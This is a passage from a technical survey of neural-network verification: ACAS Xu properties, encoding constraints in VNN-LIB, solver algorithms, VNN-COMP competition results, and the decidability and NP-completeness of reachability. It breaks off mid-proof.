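| Property | Situation | Required output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder | Clear of conflict scores at most 1500 | Holds for 41 networks, timeout for 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not highest | Holds for 1, violated for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, flying towards own aircraft | Clear of conflict is not lowest | Holds for 42 |
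| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | Clear of conflict is not lowest | Holds for 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right is lowest | Holds for 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict is lowest | Holds for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn is lowest | Timeout for 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left is lowest | Violated for 1 |
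| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left is lowest | Holds for 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict is lowest | Holds for 1 |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault, unlike the violations of property 2. The network's output did not match the lookup table, simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the authors planned to retrain the network.

Some conditions need no inequalities, because they only determine which networks to test. Properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until vertical separation is lost. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory even if the intruder is straight ahead.

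A constraint that compares scores must specify how to treat ties. The CAISAR tutorial gives two versions of "not lowest" for property 3. The first requires the "clear of conflict" score to be greater than or equal to at least one other score. The second, used in the finished file, requires that it not be less than or equal to all the others. A tie for lowest between "clear of conflict" and "weak left" satisfies the first version but violates the second. The right version depends on what the aircraft does in a tie.

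### Building blocks and their sizes

Most published properties combine a few standard constraints. Let n be the number of inputs and k the number of outputs.

The simplest input constraint restricts each input to an interval, which takes two inequalities per input, or 2n for n inputs. Property 1 is an example with n = 5.

A maximum-norm ball contains all inputs x whose coordinates each differ by at most δ from the corresponding coordinates of a given input p. Since |xi − pi| ≤ δ is equivalent to pi − δ ≤ xi ≤ pi + δ, this ball is also a box and can be described by 2n linear inequalities, two for each coordinate.

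A sum-norm ball limits the total of the differences instead:

|x1 − p1| + … + |xn − pn| ≤ δ.

Absolute values are not linear, but we can replace them with every possible choice of signs. For p = (1, 2) and δ = 1, the four choices are

(x1 − 1) + (x2 − 2) ≤ 1,
(x1 − 1) − (x2 − 2) ≤ 1,
−(x1 − 1) + (x2 − 2) ≤ 1,
−(x1 − 1) − (x2 − 2) ≤ 1.

The four inequalities together describe a diamond. For any point, the largest of the four left-hand sides is the one whose signs make both terms non-negative, so it equals the sum of the absolute values. All four inequalities therefore hold exactly when the original one does. In n dimensions, this method needs 2^n inequalities, one for each choice of signs, so it soon becomes impractical as n grows.

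Extra variables avoid the problem. Give each coordinate a variable ti and require

ti ≥ xi − pi, ti ≥ −(xi − pi), and t1 + … + tn ≤ δ.

If x is in the ball, setting each ti to |xi − pi| satisfies all of these. Conversely, each ti is at least |xi − pi|, so if the ti add up to at most δ, the absolute differences do too. This takes only 2n + 1 inequalities, but a query format may not allow such variables. In Roy and colleagues' grammar for VNN-LIB 2.0, every variable belongs to a network. One could still include the ti by adding them to the network as inputs with weight 0, which do not affect its output.

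Output properties are usually built from the condition that the network chooses class c, meaning that c's score exceeds every other score. With k classes, this takes k − 1 inequalities of the form yc > yj. The inequalities are reversed for networks like ACAS Xu, which choose the output with the lowest score.

| Building block | Inequalities | ACAS Xu (n = 5, k = 5) | Digit image (n = 784, k = 10) |
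|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for each input | 2n | 10 | 1,568 |
| Maximum-norm ball | 2n | 10 | 1,568 |
| Sum-norm ball | 2^n | 32 | about 10^236 |
| Sum-norm ball with n extra variables | 2n + 1 | 11 | 1,569 |
| Class c wins | k − 1 | 4 | 9 |

Euclidean balls are missing from the table because, like the disc in the background section, they are not semilinear.

### Local robustness for a digit image

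Suppose a network receives a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels whose brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It returns one score for each of the ten digits, and its label is the digit with the highest score. Given an image that the network correctly labels as 7, we want to know whether the label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 0.05.

The precondition is a maximum-norm ball around the original image p, with δ = 0.05. A pixel with brightness 0.50, for example, has the interval 0.45 to 0.55. A pixel with brightness 0.02 would get −0.03 to 0.07, but brightness cannot be negative, so we shorten this to 0 to 0.07. This changes some bounds but adds none, so the total is still 1,568. If the network scales its inputs, the bounds need the same conversion as in ACAS Xu.

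The postcondition is that class 7 wins. Its negation, which the query needs, joins nine inequalities with "or":

```
(assert (or
  (>= Y_0 Y_7) (>= Y_1 Y_7) (>= Y_2 Y_7)
  (>= Y_3 Y_7) (>= Y_4 Y_7) (>= Y_5 Y_7)
  (>= Y_6 Y_7) (>= Y_8 Y_7) (>= Y_9 Y_7)))
```

The file has 794 declarations and 1,568 pixel bounds, each on its own line, plus this one assertion, which explains the length that Cordeiro and colleagues complained about. People don't write such files by hand. *Examples*, part of the documentation for the DNNV framework, shows robustness as a short program that takes the image and the distance as parameters, so the same text works for any image.

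The order of the pixels is easy to get wrong. Demarchi and colleagues allow two ways to name the pixel in row 2 and column 5, counting from zero. One is X_2-5, and the other numbers all pixels in a single sequence, which they call row-major order. Counting row by row, this pixel is X_61, since 2 × 28 + 5 = 61, but the formula they print gives 2 + 28 × 5 = 142, which counts column by column. With the wrong order, the box would surround a transposed image.

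Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on an ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points with δ between 0.01 and 0.1. At the first point, the advisory could change for δ = 0.05 but not for δ = 0.025. These values of δ are presumably in scaled units, since a tenth of a foot would hardly matter. In physical units, δ = 0.1 would then allow the distance to change by about 6,026 ft, each angle by 36 degrees, the own speed by 110 ft/s and the intruder's speed by 120 ft/s, all at once. A good network may well change its advisory within such a large region. Giving each input its own interval, based for example on the accuracy of its sensor, would need no more inequalities and be easier to justify.

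### What "and" and "or" add

Assertions on separate lines must all hold, so a plain list of inequalities always describes a polytope. Assertions joined with "or" can also describe unions of polytopes.

Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder that is not roughly ahead. The intruder's direction must be between 0.7 and π radians on the left or between −π and −0.7 radians on the right, so the precondition is a union of two boxes that agree in the other four inputs. A property holds on a union exactly when it holds on each part, so the user can also write a separate file for each box and check both, even with a solver that does not accept "or". CAISAR's tutorial describes how the tool splits disjunctions for the solver Marabou, runs each part separately and combines the results.

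An exception works in a similar way. Imagine a rule that requires "clear of conflict" unless the intruder is both closer than 15,000 ft and less than 0.7 radians to either side of straight ahead. An input is outside the exception if it fails at least one of these conditions:

distance ≥ 15,000, or direction ≤ −0.7, or direction ≥ 0.7.

The exception uses three bounds, so the precondition has three cases. The cases overlap, so the solver checks some inputs twice, but this does no other harm. An exception that sets both a lower and an upper bound on m inputs gives 2m cases.

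A postcondition that uses "or" cannot be split into separate properties with the aim of proving just one of them. For example, Property 8 requires either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" to have the lowest score. The network may correctly choose the first advisory for some inputs and the second for others, so neither would have the lowest score for every input, even though the combined property is true. If a postcondition joins two conditions with "and", one can prove each separately.

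The query for property 8 needs only three cases. In a counterexample, neither "clear of conflict" nor "weak left" has the lowest score, so the lowest score belongs to "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right". Each of these three advisories gives one case, with two inequalities stating that its score is below those of "clear of conflict" and "weak left". Treating "clear of conflict" and "weak left" separately would give 4 × 4 = 16 cases, because for each of them any of the four other scores could be lower.

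The VNN-LIB grammar has no "not", so the writer has to negate the requirement by hand, swapping "and" with "or" and reversing each inequality. This is why property 2, whose requirement is a disjunction ("at least one other score is higher"), became four plain lines, while the digit's robustness requirement became a disjunction of nine cases.

### Boxes or general polytopes

Most of these examples use boxes for the inputs, although linear constraints allow much more. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a system that generates properties from data, also uses boxes for its preconditions, with intervals for its postconditions. Jin, Liao and colleagues chose this form because it can express many practical safety properties, such as robustness in the maximum norm or limits on a control signal, and because current solvers check it efficiently. They leave other polytopes to future work.

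A limit on a control signal is easy to write with intervals. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise control network that receives a car's speed, its speed relative to the car in front, and the distance between them. For speeds from 0 to 50, relative speeds from −50 to 50 and distances from 0 to 150, the suggested acceleration must be between −3 and 1. But intervals on the outputs are too restrictive for ACAS Xu, because they cannot directly express that one score is lower than another.

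Boxes are also convenient. Each bound concerns a single quantity, so an engineer can check it separately. Solvers that calculate bounds layer by layer, as we did for the maximum network, can start directly from a box. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for another verification tool, NNV, loads a property as a list of lower bounds, a list of upper bounds and a set of output constraints. This format has no obvious place for an inequality that involves several inputs.

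What a box cannot express is a relationship between inputs. Property 1 is about an intruder that is much slower than the own aircraft, which is naturally a statement about the difference between two speeds. The box instead sets a separate limit on each speed, 1,145 and 60 ft/s. The difference is therefore always at least 1,085 ft/s, but the box excludes other encounters with the same difference, such as speeds of 1,200 and 115. A general polytope can include them all with a single inequality:

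own speed − intruder speed ≥ 1,085.

In scaled numbers, this becomes 1,100·X_3 − 1,200·X_4 ≥ 1,035, or in VNN-LIB:

```
(assert (>= (- (* 1100.0 X_3) (* 1200.0 X_4)) 1035.0))
```

Within the allowed speeds, the pairs that satisfy this inequality form a triangle with two sides of 115 ft/s and an area of 6,612.5. The box covers 55 × 60 = 3,300 of that area, almost exactly half, and no other box inside the triangle would cover noticeably more.

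If a solver accepts only boxes, the user can give it a box that contains the whole triangle, with an own speed of at least 1,085 ft/s and an intruder speed of at most 115 ft/s. A proof for this box covers every encounter in the triangle. But the box also includes encounters outside the triangle, such as an own speed of 1,085 and an intruder speed of 115, which differ by only 970 ft/s. If the solver finds a counterexample there, the original property may still be true. The user can then cover the triangle with smaller boxes, which takes more queries, or switch to a solver that accepts the inequality.

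## How a solver checks a property made of linear constraints

Checking a property of a ReLU network comes down to solving linear programs, often a great many of them. The maximum network from the background section is small enough to do the whole job by hand. It computes

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2),

and the property this time is that if 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, then 1 ≤ y ≤ 3.

### From a property to linear programs

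The solver starts from the negated postcondition. An output violates 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 if y > 3 or y < 1, and the solver can check these two cases separately. The property holds only if neither case can occur for any allowed input.

Fixing an activation pattern makes the network a single affine map. It also adds an inequality for each unit, requiring the unit's sum to be at least 0 if the unit is on and at most 0 if it is off. Ehlers lets a sum of exactly 0 count as either on or off, which keeps the inequalities non-strict. This is harmless because the unit outputs 0 in both cases.

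Everything is now linear in the input x:

Ax ≤ b, Gx ≤ h, and c·(Wx + v) > e.

The first part is the precondition, the second is the activation pattern, and the third is the violated inequality, where Wx + v is the affine map that the network computes under this pattern. Together they form one linear program. To avoid the strict inequality, the solver can maximize c·(Wx + v) and compare the result with e.

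The maximum network has three units and so eight possible on/off patterns. On the whole square, x2 is at least 1, so the second unit is always on and the third is always off. Only the first unit can switch, because its sum x1 − x2 lies between −3 and 1.

| First unit | Added inequality | Output | Can y > 3? | Can y < 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | x1 ≥ x2 | y = x1 | No, x1 ≤ 2 | No, x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 1 |
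| off | x1 ≤ x2 | y = x2 | No, x2 ≤ 3 | No, x2 ≥ 1 |

Two linear programs prove y ≤ 3, and two more prove y ≥ 1. Without the added inequality x1 ≥ x2 in the first row, the point (0, 1) would look like a counterexample to y ≥ 1, with y = 0, although the first unit is off there and the real output is 1.

With the upper bound lowered to 2.5, the first row still has no solution, since x1 cannot exceed 2. The second row requires x2 > 2.5 and x1 ≤ x2, and maximizing x2 gives a point such as (0, 3). Running the network on this point gives y = 3, so y ≤ 2.5 is false.

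An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, each either active or inactive, so there are 2^300 possible activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of them never occur inside a given input box, but finding the ones that do is hard, and the general verification problem is NP-complete. Practical solvers therefore try to check many patterns at once.

### The triangle relaxation

One way to do this is to stop insisting on the exact ReLU. Write z for the sum x1 − x2. Between z = −3 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) runs flat from (−3, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). A straight line from the first of these points to the last closes a triangle. The relaxation allows the unit's output r to be anywhere in this triangle:

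r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ (z + 3)/4.

For a sum z between a negative l and a positive u, Ehlers bounds the unit's output r by r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which gives the upper edge of the triangle. If l and u have the same sign, the unit cannot switch between inactive and active, so no triangle is needed.

These inequalities are linear, so a single linear program now covers both states of the unit. The output is y = r + x2, and therefore

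y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 3)/4 + x2 = (x1 + 3x2 + 3)/4.

On the square, the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 3.5 at (2, 3). This bound is tighter than the 4 we got from intervals. It matches the bound that Dvijotham and colleagues' method gave with λ = 1/4, because 1/4 is the slope of the upper line.

However, like the interval bound, the bound of 3.5 is not enough to determine whether y ≤ 3 holds. At (2, 3), the triangle allows r = 0.5, but the real unit outputs 0 and the network outputs 3.

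The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. With the unit on, y = x1 ≤ 2, and with the unit off, y = x2 ≤ 3, so the property holds. For this network, the two cases are the same two linear programs as in the table. In a network with hundreds of units, the solver can split a few units and keep triangles for the rest, so it may not have to check most of the patterns individually.

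The solver can also split the input region, for example by cutting the square at x2 = 2. In the upper half, x1 ≤ 2 ≤ x2, so the first unit is off and y = x2 ≤ 3. In the lower half, the first unit outputs at most 1 and x2 is at most 2, so y ≤ 3. After this cut, interval arithmetic is enough without the triangle. This kind of splitting works best when the network has few inputs.

### Getting more out of each linear program

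Ehlers adds the negated inequality to the relaxed program before computing bounds, which can make a split unnecessary. A counterexample to y ≤ 3 needs y > 3, so by the bound above x1 + 3x2 > 9. Since x1 ≤ 2, x2 > 7/3 and x1 − x2 < −1/3. The first unit is therefore off in any counterexample, but then y = x2 ≤ 3, so no counterexample exists. In a larger network, Ehlers minimises and maximises each unit's value in this way, uses the new bounds to draw smaller triangles, and can repeat this.

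In Ehlers's solver, a satisfiability solver, which searches through true-or-false choices, decides which units are on and off. A linear program checks whether the choices so far can still lead to a counterexample, with triangles for the undecided units. If they can't, the solver records a rule that excludes this combination. Short rules are valuable because they exclude more patterns. For example, a rule about only three of 300 units excludes an eighth of all patterns. To find short rules, Ehlers lets each decided unit violate its inequalities by some amount, with a penalty, and minimises the total penalty. Units that don't need to violate their inequalities did not contribute to the conflict and can be left out of the rule.

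The amount of splitting depends on how a network is built, not just on the function it computes. A single max-pooling unit, which outputs the largest of its inputs and is used in image networks, could replace our whole maximum network, and its interval bound on the square would be exactly 3. Conversely, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, Relusplitter, that rewrites existing networks so that more of their units can switch, without changing the function they compute. The verification tool PyRAT solved 99.5% of the ACAS Xu instances that year but only 35% of Relusplitter's. The comparison is rough, because Relusplitter also draws on three sets of image networks.

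### Moving the output condition into the network

So far the solver has handled the output condition separately from the network. Ehlers points out that one can build the condition into the network instead, by adding an output that is at least 0 exactly when the condition holds.

For a single inequality this takes one affine unit. The question whether y > 3 becomes the question whether v > 0, where v = y − 3. For a question with "or", v has to be the larger of two numbers, and the maximum network already shows how to compute that: max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. An output violates 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 if y − 3 or 1 − y is positive, so

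v = max(y − 3, 1 − y) = ReLU(2y − 4) + 1 − y.

For y = 2 this gives −1, which is not a violation, and for y = 3.5 it gives 0.5, which is. A question with "and" needs the smaller of two numbers a and b, which is a − ReLU(a − b). By nesting these operations, we can turn any combination of linear output conditions into a slightly larger network with one output v and ask whether v > 0. This adds a few more units that may switch.

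The trick is useful when a solver or file format is limited. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the allowed range for the output is a linear function of the input. This was difficult to write in VNN-LIB 1.0, so the benchmark's proposers carried the inputs past the network to its output and added a linear layer there, according to Kaulen and colleagues. They could then write the property as ordinary bounds on outputs.

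### Reluplex and the simplex algorithm

Reluplex extends the standard simplex algorithm, which changes a few variables at a time until all constraints hold. Simplex takes exponential time in the worst case, but Ehlers notes that it is often faster in practice than methods guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

Reluplex treats a ReLU unit's input sum z and output r as separate variables. It first satisfies the linear constraints while allowing r to differ from ReLU(z), then repairs the mismatches.

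Suppose the algorithm is checking the false property y ≤ 2.5. It might first reach x1 = 0, x2 = 2 and r = 1, which gives y = r + x2 = 3 and satisfies all the linear constraints. But z is −2, so r should be 0. Setting r to 0 lowers y to 2, which no longer violates the property. The simplex algorithm then raises x2 to 3, and y is 3 again. This time z = −3 and r = 0 match, so (0, 3) is a real counterexample.

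The property y ≤ 3 is true, so repairs of this kind can never succeed. The algorithm splits a unit into its on and off cases only if it has to repair that unit repeatedly. It may therefore leave many units undecided, which is its main advantage over trying every pattern.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Companies have long used such programs for scheduling and logistics, and good commercial solvers exist. To use one here, give each unit that can switch a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For our first unit, the constraints are

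r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ a, r ≤ z + 3(1 − a).

With a = 1, the last inequality becomes r ≤ z, so r = z. With a = 0, the third becomes r ≤ 0, so r = 0. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

Solvers for these programs usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Adding three times the third inequality to the fourth then eliminates a and leaves 4r ≤ z + 3, the upper line of the triangle. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts with the triangle relaxation, and requiring a to be 0 or 1 is the case split. The numbers 1 and 3 in the constraints come from the bounds on z, so tighter bounds help here too. For smaller networks, the tool α,β-CROWN, which has won the two most recent competitions, computes tight bounds by another method and then uses mixed-integer programming, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

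### Reachable sets

Albarghouthi divides verification methods into constraint-based ones, which solve a system of constraints and are complete, and abstraction-based ones, which run the network on an infinite set of inputs at once and are approximate. Reluplex and mixed-integer programming are constraint-based. Methods that calculate reachable sets also run the network on a whole region of inputs at once, but they can be exact.

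They can be exact because an affine map turns a polytope into another polytope, and a ReLU cuts a polytope along the line where the ReLU's input is 0. In our example, the line x1 = x2 cuts off a small triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The outputs from this triangle run from 1 to 2, and those from the rest of the square run from 1 to 3. The set of reachable outputs is therefore exactly the interval from 1 to 3, which is enough to decide every property with this precondition. These methods can also find all counterexamples instead of just one. The counterexamples to y ≤ 2.5 are the inputs with x2 > 2.5, which make up a quarter of the square.

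The number of pieces can double with every unit that switches. The tools nnenum and NNV store each piece as a star set, which describes a polytope as the image of a simpler one under an affine map. According to Kaulen and colleagues, to save computation, NNV first tests sample inputs for a counterexample, then computes sets that are somewhat too large, and computes exact sets only if those steps fail.

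Other tools, such as CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes instead of cutting exactly. A zonotope is the shape that results from applying an affine map to a box. An affine layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope, but cutting a zonotope usually produces a shape that isn't one, so these tools have to enclose the result of each ReLU in a slightly larger zonotope. They split the problem when the enclosure is too loose.

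### Linear bounds with branch and bound

The most successful method at present avoids linear programming solvers for most of its work. Look again at the bound

y ≤ (x1 + 3x2 + 3)/4.

Both variables have positive coefficients, so setting each to its upper limit gives the maximum over the box. This takes a few multiplications. For a deeper network, the tool works backward from the output, replacing the ReLUs in each layer with straight lines until only the inputs are left. It uses the upper or lower line depending on the sign of the coefficient.

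The upper line of the triangle is fixed, but there is a choice for the lower one. Any line r ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is correct. In our example it gives

y ≥ αx1 + (1 − α)x2 ≥ 1 − α,

so α = 0 proves y ≥ 1, while α = 1 proves only y ≥ 0. With thousands of units nobody can choose these slopes by hand. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to adjusting them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that people use to train networks.

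If the bound is too weak, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits a unit or an input range, bounds each case separately, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again. The β part of the method adds the inequality from each split, such as x1 − x2 ≤ 0, to the bound calculation. All of this is arithmetic on large matrices, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once. The competition's organisers found this combination in the best-performing tools in 2025 and 2026.

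### ACAS Xu since 2017

In 2017, Reluplex determined whether the property held in all but five of the 171 checks summarized in the previous section's table. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days.

The competition tests the first four properties on all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 cases, and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Ladner and colleagues report the same totals for three tools in July 2026. These results are due partly to better algorithms, but also to the competition's machines, which have either a graphics processor or 64 virtual processors, and to the years tool developers have had to practise on these networks.

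### The competition's rules and rankings

In VNN-COMP, each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits may total at most six hours. Teams run their tools on rented machines of equal cost and choose the tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets.

The methods above determine the form of the properties. A specification may join inequalities with "and" to form groups, and join the groups with "or", for both inputs and outputs. Each group defines a polytope, so a solver that can handle one polytope can check any permitted specification one group at a time. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows more, including several networks and nonlinear operations. All the regular benchmarks of 2026 were also available in version 1.0, but four of the six extended-track benchmarks were available only in version 2.0.

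A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it; otherwise it enters the extended track. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025, and 24 regular and 6 extended in 2026. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the other tools get a proportional share, so a perfect score on the regular track was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. The table shows the seven tools ranked in 2025 and one newcomer.

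| Tool | Main method | Score 2025 | ACAS Xu solved 2025 | Score 2026 | ACAS Xu solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 100% | 2,344.0 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | Search over patterns with learned rules | 1,430.2 | 100% | 1,725.5 | 98.4% |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 99.5% | 1,813.6 | 100% |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 987.2 | 98.4% | 1,055.5 | 98.9% |
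| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 59.1% | 1,149.5 | 95.2% |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 100% | 489.3 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 86.6% | 450.8 | 84.4% |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of methods | – | – | 2,278.6 | 100% |

Vibecheck came second among 13 tools in 2026. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but that does not prove it is sound.

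The results of another newcomer, SuperSimple, give a rough idea of how many instances are easy. It searches for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

### What a "holds" in the results means

A high score does not guarantee that every reported proof is correct. In 2025, every property in the SoundnessBench benchmark was false by design, with a counterexample that the usual attacks have difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. CORA reported that 18 of the properties hold and NeuralSAT reported that 12 do, and the main scoring gave both tools points for these answers. Kaulen and colleagues also published a second scoring, which tolerated small rounding differences when checking counterexamples. In that scoring,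 the number of wrong answers rose by exactly 18 for CORA and 12 for NeuralSAT.

Some tools can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer calls its "holds" verdicts high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The reliability of a verdict therefore depends on which tool produced it and in which mode. The organisers already require a counterexample when a tool reports that a property fails, and they hope eventually to require a proof that others can check when a tool reports that a property holds.

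### Large networks and hard ones

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet16 instances, nnenum solved 83.3%, PyRAT 77.8% and NNV 5.6%. The instances allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If only a few pixels may change, many units probably cannot switch between active and inactive, so the network's size matters much less.

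Small networks can be harder to check than large ones. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved only 62.5% of the instances in a benchmark of two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. The tool's team had proposed this benchmark too and had removed the instances that simple methods could solve, so the figure is weak evidence of how the tool performs on an average image. By contrast, five tools solved every instance of a benchmark whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

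In a less selective test, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust. Ladner and colleagues report that he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per property. The tool reached no verdict on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or about 5%. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. The network with the highest share was a wider version of one on which the tool left 6.6% undecided.

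## Why linear constraints keep the question decidable, and how hard it remains

A question is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. The case splits in the previous section show that standard properties of ReLU networks are decidable, since a network has finitely many activation patterns and each one leaves only linear programs to solve. Linear conditions also make a much larger class of questions decidable, including some that no single counterexample can refute. These questions are decidable because semilinear sets stay semilinear under all the operations involved.

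### Closure of semilinear sets

A semilinear set is a finite union of polytopes, so we can form the union of two semilinear sets by joining their lists of polytopes. To intersect them, we intersect each polytope on one list with each polytope on the other by combining their inequalities. The complement of a polytope, like the region outside a box, is a union of halfspaces with strict inequalities, so the complement of a semilinear set is an intersection of such unions.

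Going backwards through a ReLU network also preserves semilinearity. As in the previous section, each activation pattern turns an output condition into linear inequalities on x, and we take the union over all patterns. For example, the maximum network outputs a number between 1 and 2 exactly if

(x1 ≥ x2 and 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 2) or (x1 < x2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 2).

These inputs form an L-shaped region with two unbounded arms, so the set of inputs that produce even a single interval of outputs may not be a polytope.

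Going forwards means finding all outputs that some allowed input produces, so the inputs have to disappear from the description. Take the square 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3 with the first unit on, where y = x1 and x2 ≤ x1. An output y is reachable if 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 and some x2 satisfies

1 ≤ x2, x2 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ y.

Such an x2 exists exactly when the lower bound is at most each upper bound, which here means 1 ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y. The reachable outputs are therefore those with 1 ≤ y ≤ 2. This method, called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, can remove any variable from any system of linear inequalities.

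The lists of polytopes can become very long. A point outside ten boxes in five dimensions violates at least one of the ten inequalities that define each box, which gives up to 10^10 combinations. Closure guarantees that an algorithm exists, but it may be far too slow to use.

### A logic for networks

Bollig writes questions about networks in linear real arithmetic. Its formulas compare sums a1x1 + … + anxn + b with rational coefficients, and combine these comparisons using "not", "or" and "there is an x such that". These are enough to define "and", "for all", "=" and "<". By the closure argument, every such formula describes a semilinear set.

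To this Bollig adds statements of the form N(x) = y, and calls the result neural network logic. If N is a ReLU network, these statements add convenience but no expressive power, because each one translates back into linear real arithmetic. For the maximum network, N(x1, x2) = y becomes: there are r1, r2 and r3 such that

(x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and r1 = 0) or (x1 − x2 > 0 and r1 = x1 − x2),
(x2 ≤ 0 and r2 = 0) or (x2 > 0 and r2 = x2),
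(−x2 ≤ 0 and r3 = 0) or (−x2 > 0 and r3 = −x2), and
y = r1 + r2 − r3.

The translation uses one "or" per unit instead of a separate case for each activation pattern, so its length grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

We can now state that the network really computes the maximum, for all inputs and not just those in a box: for all x1, x2 and y, if N(x1, x2) = y, then x1 ≤ y, x2 ≤ y, and y equals x1 or x2. We can also say that a network with two inputs and two outputs is surjective, meaning that it can produce every pair of outputs:

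for all y1, y2 there are x1, x2 such that N(x1, x2) = (y1, y2).

This formula alternates between "for all" and "there are", so a single input cannot refute it the way it can refute a standard property. Refuting surjectivity requires naming an output and proving that no input produces it. For example, ReLU(x) is not surjective because it never outputs −1.

Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide all these formulas. The proof represents real numbers as infinite binary strings and uses automata, simple machines that process a string one symbol at a time. Some numbers have two representations, such as 110.1000… and 110.0111… for 6.5, so one automaton checks whether two strings represent the same number. Others check addition and comparison. Combining these automata according to the formula's structure gives one large automaton that accepts some string exactly when the formula is true. Bollig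 cites a doubly exponential upper bound on the size of such automata, so this is a proof of decidability more than a practical method.

### Short certificates

Most properties need no alternation, and for them we can say much more precisely how hard the question is. Wurm studies two problems, both of which take a network N, a list A of linear inequalities on the inputs and a list B on the outputs:

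- Reachability: is there an x satisfying A such that N(x) satisfies B?
- Verification: does N(x) satisfy B for every x satisfying A?

A problem is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is in co-NP if the same is true for instances with the answer "no".

Reachability is in NP because an activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU unit, is a certificate that can be checked by solving one linear program. Verification is in co-NP because a false property has a certificate consisting of an activation pattern and the index of an output inequality that fails. For an ACAS Xu network, this certificate is 300 bits plus the index.

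Unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt, some true properties have no short proof in any format that a computer can check quickly. The competition organisers hope to require a proof for every "holds" verdict, which is reasonable for many instances, but some proofs may be enormous.

Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The claim is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network and looking at the output. But inputs are real numbers, and the argument did not limit how many digits they might need.

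Activation patterns avoid this difficulty. Sälzer and Lange (2022) also used them to show that the original idea works. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. So if a counterexample exists, there is one short enough to write down exactly.

Checking a network with k ReLU units takes at most 2^k linear programs, one per activation pattern, so for any fixed k the problem takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The conditions can also combine inequalities with "or" and "not" without taking the problem out of NP, because the certificate can record which part of each "or" is true along with the pattern.

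### Why the problem is hard

To show that reachability is at least as hard as everything else in NP, one translates a known hard problem into it. The usual choice is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula like this one true:

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not x" is 1 − x, and a clause with the three values a, b and c becomes

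1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three are 0 and otherwise 1. The network adds up the clauses, and the output condition requires the total to equal the number of clauses.

This would be the whole proof if inputs could only be 0 or 1, but linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot exclude the numbers in between. Katz and colleagues therefore added a small component for each input,

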